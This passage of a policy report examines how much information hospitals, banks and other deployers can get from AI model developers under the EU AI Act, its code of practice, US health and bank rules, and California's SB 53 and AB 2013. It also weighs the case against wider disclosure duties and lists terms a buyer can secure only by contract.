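| Access to the model | Queries, reasoning traces, copies from during training, versions without refusal training, filters that can be switched off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective, direct access to the filters |
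| Information | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, short statements about internal tests, safeguards and their performance | Methods behind the internal tests, settings used in deployment | Full internal reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A release decision that depends on the result |

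The levels are an interpretation, and a developer could dispute parts of it. Under the code, developers should provide the least restricted versions in connection with monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should also get them before release, because the cost and security risk are about the same. They base "best practice" and "state of the art" largely on what companies had publicly reported doing, so the standard could fall if companies offered less. For example, their evidence for log-probabilities dates from 2023, and the largest developers have since restricted access to them.

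Outside evaluators had also received less time than the code's usual minimum of 20 business days. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 for a narrower review.

None of this gives a hospital or a bank any access. The evaluators look for dangers such as a model helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and a buyer benefits only if it can read their findings.

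### A bank that buys a model for recruitment

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to find out what evidence the high-risk rules would require. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, considers a hypothetical bank that builds a recruitment system on another company's language model without training the model further. The model extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

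Because the bank builds the system, it must show that the system complies, even though the model performs most of its functions. Punzi and colleagues divided the requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The bank can answer some of these alone but needs the developer's help with others.

- **Does the system score some groups lower?** The bank can submit CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or background and compare the scores. Query access is enough.
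- **Which details affect the score?** The bank can remove items from a CV one at a time. With an open model it could also trace how each item contributes to the output.
- **How does the model arrive at a score?** The bank depends on the developer's model card and whatever else the developer supplies. Annex XII does not list training methods or the reasons behind design choices.
- **Could an update change the ranking?** Article 53 obliges the developer to keep its documentation up to date, but Annex XII does not mention advance notice. The bank may find out only when its own monitoring detects a change.
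- **Why did this applicant fail?** The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. The recruiter has to get it from the bank's system, and the bank may not be able to say why the model gave a low score.

Punzi and colleagues conclude that companies in the bank's position need more of the information that Annex XI reserves for authorities, and that the code's form leaves out most of that information. Their study compares legal texts with an imagined system and does not document any developer refusing a request. Nobody has yet tested the questions in a real recruitment project.

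Seeing more of the information listed in Annex XI would also be of limited help to the bank. A description of the training method would not show whether the bank's system scores women lower, and the bank can measure that itself. It cannot easily discover faults the developer knows about, planned changes or unfavourable results from the developer's internal tests, and Annex XI covers only some of these.

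Another part of the Act, the European Commission's *Article 25*, may help more. It requires the builder of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. The 2026 amendment explicitly lists AI models among those parts, and the article's open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models. But the article is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so the recruitment system's builder cannot rely on it before December 2027.

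If the bank instead takes a finished general-purpose chatbot and starts using it to select applicants, the bank becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate with the bank. Under the amended text, this includes providing, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank could then be left without the information it most needs.

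A supplier's documents also contain little information about how an organisation will use the product. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026, *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*) helped to assess a recruitment tool at a large public body. They mapped how information flowed through both the supplier's software and the organisation's own hiring process, because a fault can arise where the two meet. For instance, a supplier might document a score as one input among several, but only the deployer could report that its recruiters read just the top ten names.

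### Older rules in US health care and banking

US rules for health software were more specific. In January 2024 the federal health department published a rule, HTI-1, for certified electronic health record systems. A developer that supplied a predictive tool with such a system had to let users see 31 facts about the tool. These included its intended use, uses to avoid, the data behind it, how the developer had checked it for fairness, its measured performance, the results of any testing on outside data, and the schedule for updates.

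This list is much closer to what a hospital needs than Annex XII is, and it goes to the tool's users as well as to the company that builds the tool into its product. If the list had existed when hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, they could have looked up whether anyone had tested the model elsewhere. But the rule let developers mark some facts, including outside test results, as unavailable. It did not require developers to supply the facts for tools that a hospital bought separately from another company, and it set no minimum performance.

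In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. A US hospital should therefore check that they are still in the certification rules before relying on them. It can still use the 2024 list as a template for its own questions.

Bank supervisors put the duty on the buyer instead. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, in which they told banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build. They expected banks to ask vendors for evidence of how a product was developed, its test results and its limitations, and then check its performance on their own data. If a vendor kept code or other details secret, which the regulators accepted might happen, the bank was to rely more on testing how the outputs respond to changed inputs and on comparisons with other models. Banks were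 also expected to have a plan for losing the vendor's support.

The 2011 approach places no legal duty on the vendor, so it does not guarantee that a bank will receive any particular fact. Instead, a vendor risks losing its bank customers if its product cannot pass validation. A vendor's trade secrecy does not excuse the bank from testing. Supervisors can replace guidance without new legislation, so a bank needs to check which text its supervisor now applies and whether that text covers language models.

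### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time it releases such a model, the developer must publish a report with the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must separately publish the framework they use to manage such risks.

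SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A triage model that misses one urgent message in ten falls outside that definition, so the developer need not publish its error rate. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

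The other law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The law does not give buyers a right to search the data or have the summary verified.

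| Rules | Facts they provide for | Important omissions for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | Basic facts and data sources, for companies building on the model; a public data summary | Listed test results, errors by group, advance notice of changes |
| EU, Article 25 (not yet applied) | Whatever a high-risk system's builder needs to comply, under a written agreement | A fixed list; help from a provider that has ruled out high-risk use of its system |
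| EU code of practice | Documentation on a standard form; "appropriate" access for outside evaluators | Access for ordinary buyers; any duty on developers that have not signed |
| US health rule, as issued in 2024 | 31 facts about a predictive tool, for its users | Tools bought separately; facts the developer marks as unavailable |
| US bank guidance, as issued in 2011 | An expectation that banks obtain evidence and test for themselves | A legal duty on the vendor |
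| California, SB 53 | Public reports on the largest models and their catastrophic risks | Ordinary errors in a particular use |
| California, AB 2013 | A public summary of training data | Search and verification |

### The case against wider duties

Requiring developers to disclose more would have costs, and buyers could pay some of them. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines the written agreements under Article 25 with these costs in mind. The series it belongs to received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in narrow disclosure duties.

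If 2,000 customers each sent a developer 25 questions about the same model, the developer would have 50,000 to answer, and trivial questions could delay urgent ones. Schnurr would let suppliers decline any request that the customer cannot link to a specific legal duty. Questions that every customer asks take less work, because the developer can answer them once for each version and publish the answers.

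Long supply chains make this harder. A bank may buy from a software company that rents a model through a cloud service, and may not know who all the suppliers are. Schnurr recommends that each company deal only with its direct suppliers, which then get answers from theirs. This keeps contracts simpler, but a warning can be lost or delayed at each company it passes through. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act contains little about the obligations that suppliers further up the chain have to each other.

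Suppliers have a stronger case for keeping some facts secret than others. Training recipes and source code could directly help a competitor. Suppliers may also consider performance figures commercially sensitive, but a buyer cannot judge a product's safety without them, and nearly all the large developers already publish the favourable ones. Schnurr suggests that a regulator or a trusted third party check information that is too sensitive to give to customers. Article 25 does not by itself provide for either arrangement. A contract could bring in the third party, but sending the information to a regulator instead of the customer would need official guidance.

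Security concerns are strongest for the information given to evaluators. The exact thresholds of a safety filter, or a collection of prompts that defeat it, would help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another, and that a developer may not have the staff to supervise evaluators. They think the kinds of controls already proposed for supervised access can contain most of these risks. A hospital does not need thresholds or attack prompts, so security is a poor reason to withhold error rates from it.

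The most serious objection is that suppliers may withdraw from high-risk uses. If the duties attached to medical or recruitment uses look expensive or unclear, a developer can forbid those uses, and a hospital may lose access to the best model for its patients. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses unless they market their product for such uses or knowingly accept them. Without that exception, a developer could avoid the duties by forbidding medical use in its terms while still earning revenue from hospitals.

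Barrett and colleagues sensibly propose that each organisation should assess the risks it knows substantially more about than others in the chain do. The developer would report known faults and changes, and the hospital would measure errors on its own patients, so neither would have to duplicate the other's work.

### What a buyer can get only by contract

The laws leave several useful facts to negotiation. A contract can require:

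- notice before the model, its filters or its standing instructions change, with enough time to repeat the hospital's tests;
- continued access to the tested version for a fixed period;
- results by language and patient group, including unfavourable ones;
- prompt warning of faults and incidents that other customers have reported;
- log-probabilities, if the hospital's tests depend on them;
- permission to show the documents to an auditor or another hospital.

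A single hospital has little power to negotiate with a large developer. Punzi and colleagues say the same of companies that build on a model, because the developer usually has the data, the expertise and the stronger bargaining position. Standard contract terms would help, and Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish voluntary ones, but it had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026. Public bodies can start from the model contract clauses for buying AI that a European procurement group drafted with the Commission's support in 2023. Hospitals that buy together could also insist on terms that one hospital could not get.

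The hospital's contract will normally be with the software company, which can pass on only what its suppliers have promised. If the software company guarantees 60 days' notice of any change but the developer can replace the model with only 14 days' notice, the hospital could claim for breach of contract but would not have time to retest. Before signing, the hospital should ask to see the developer's terms on changes, incidents and permitted uses, and check that they match the software company's terms.
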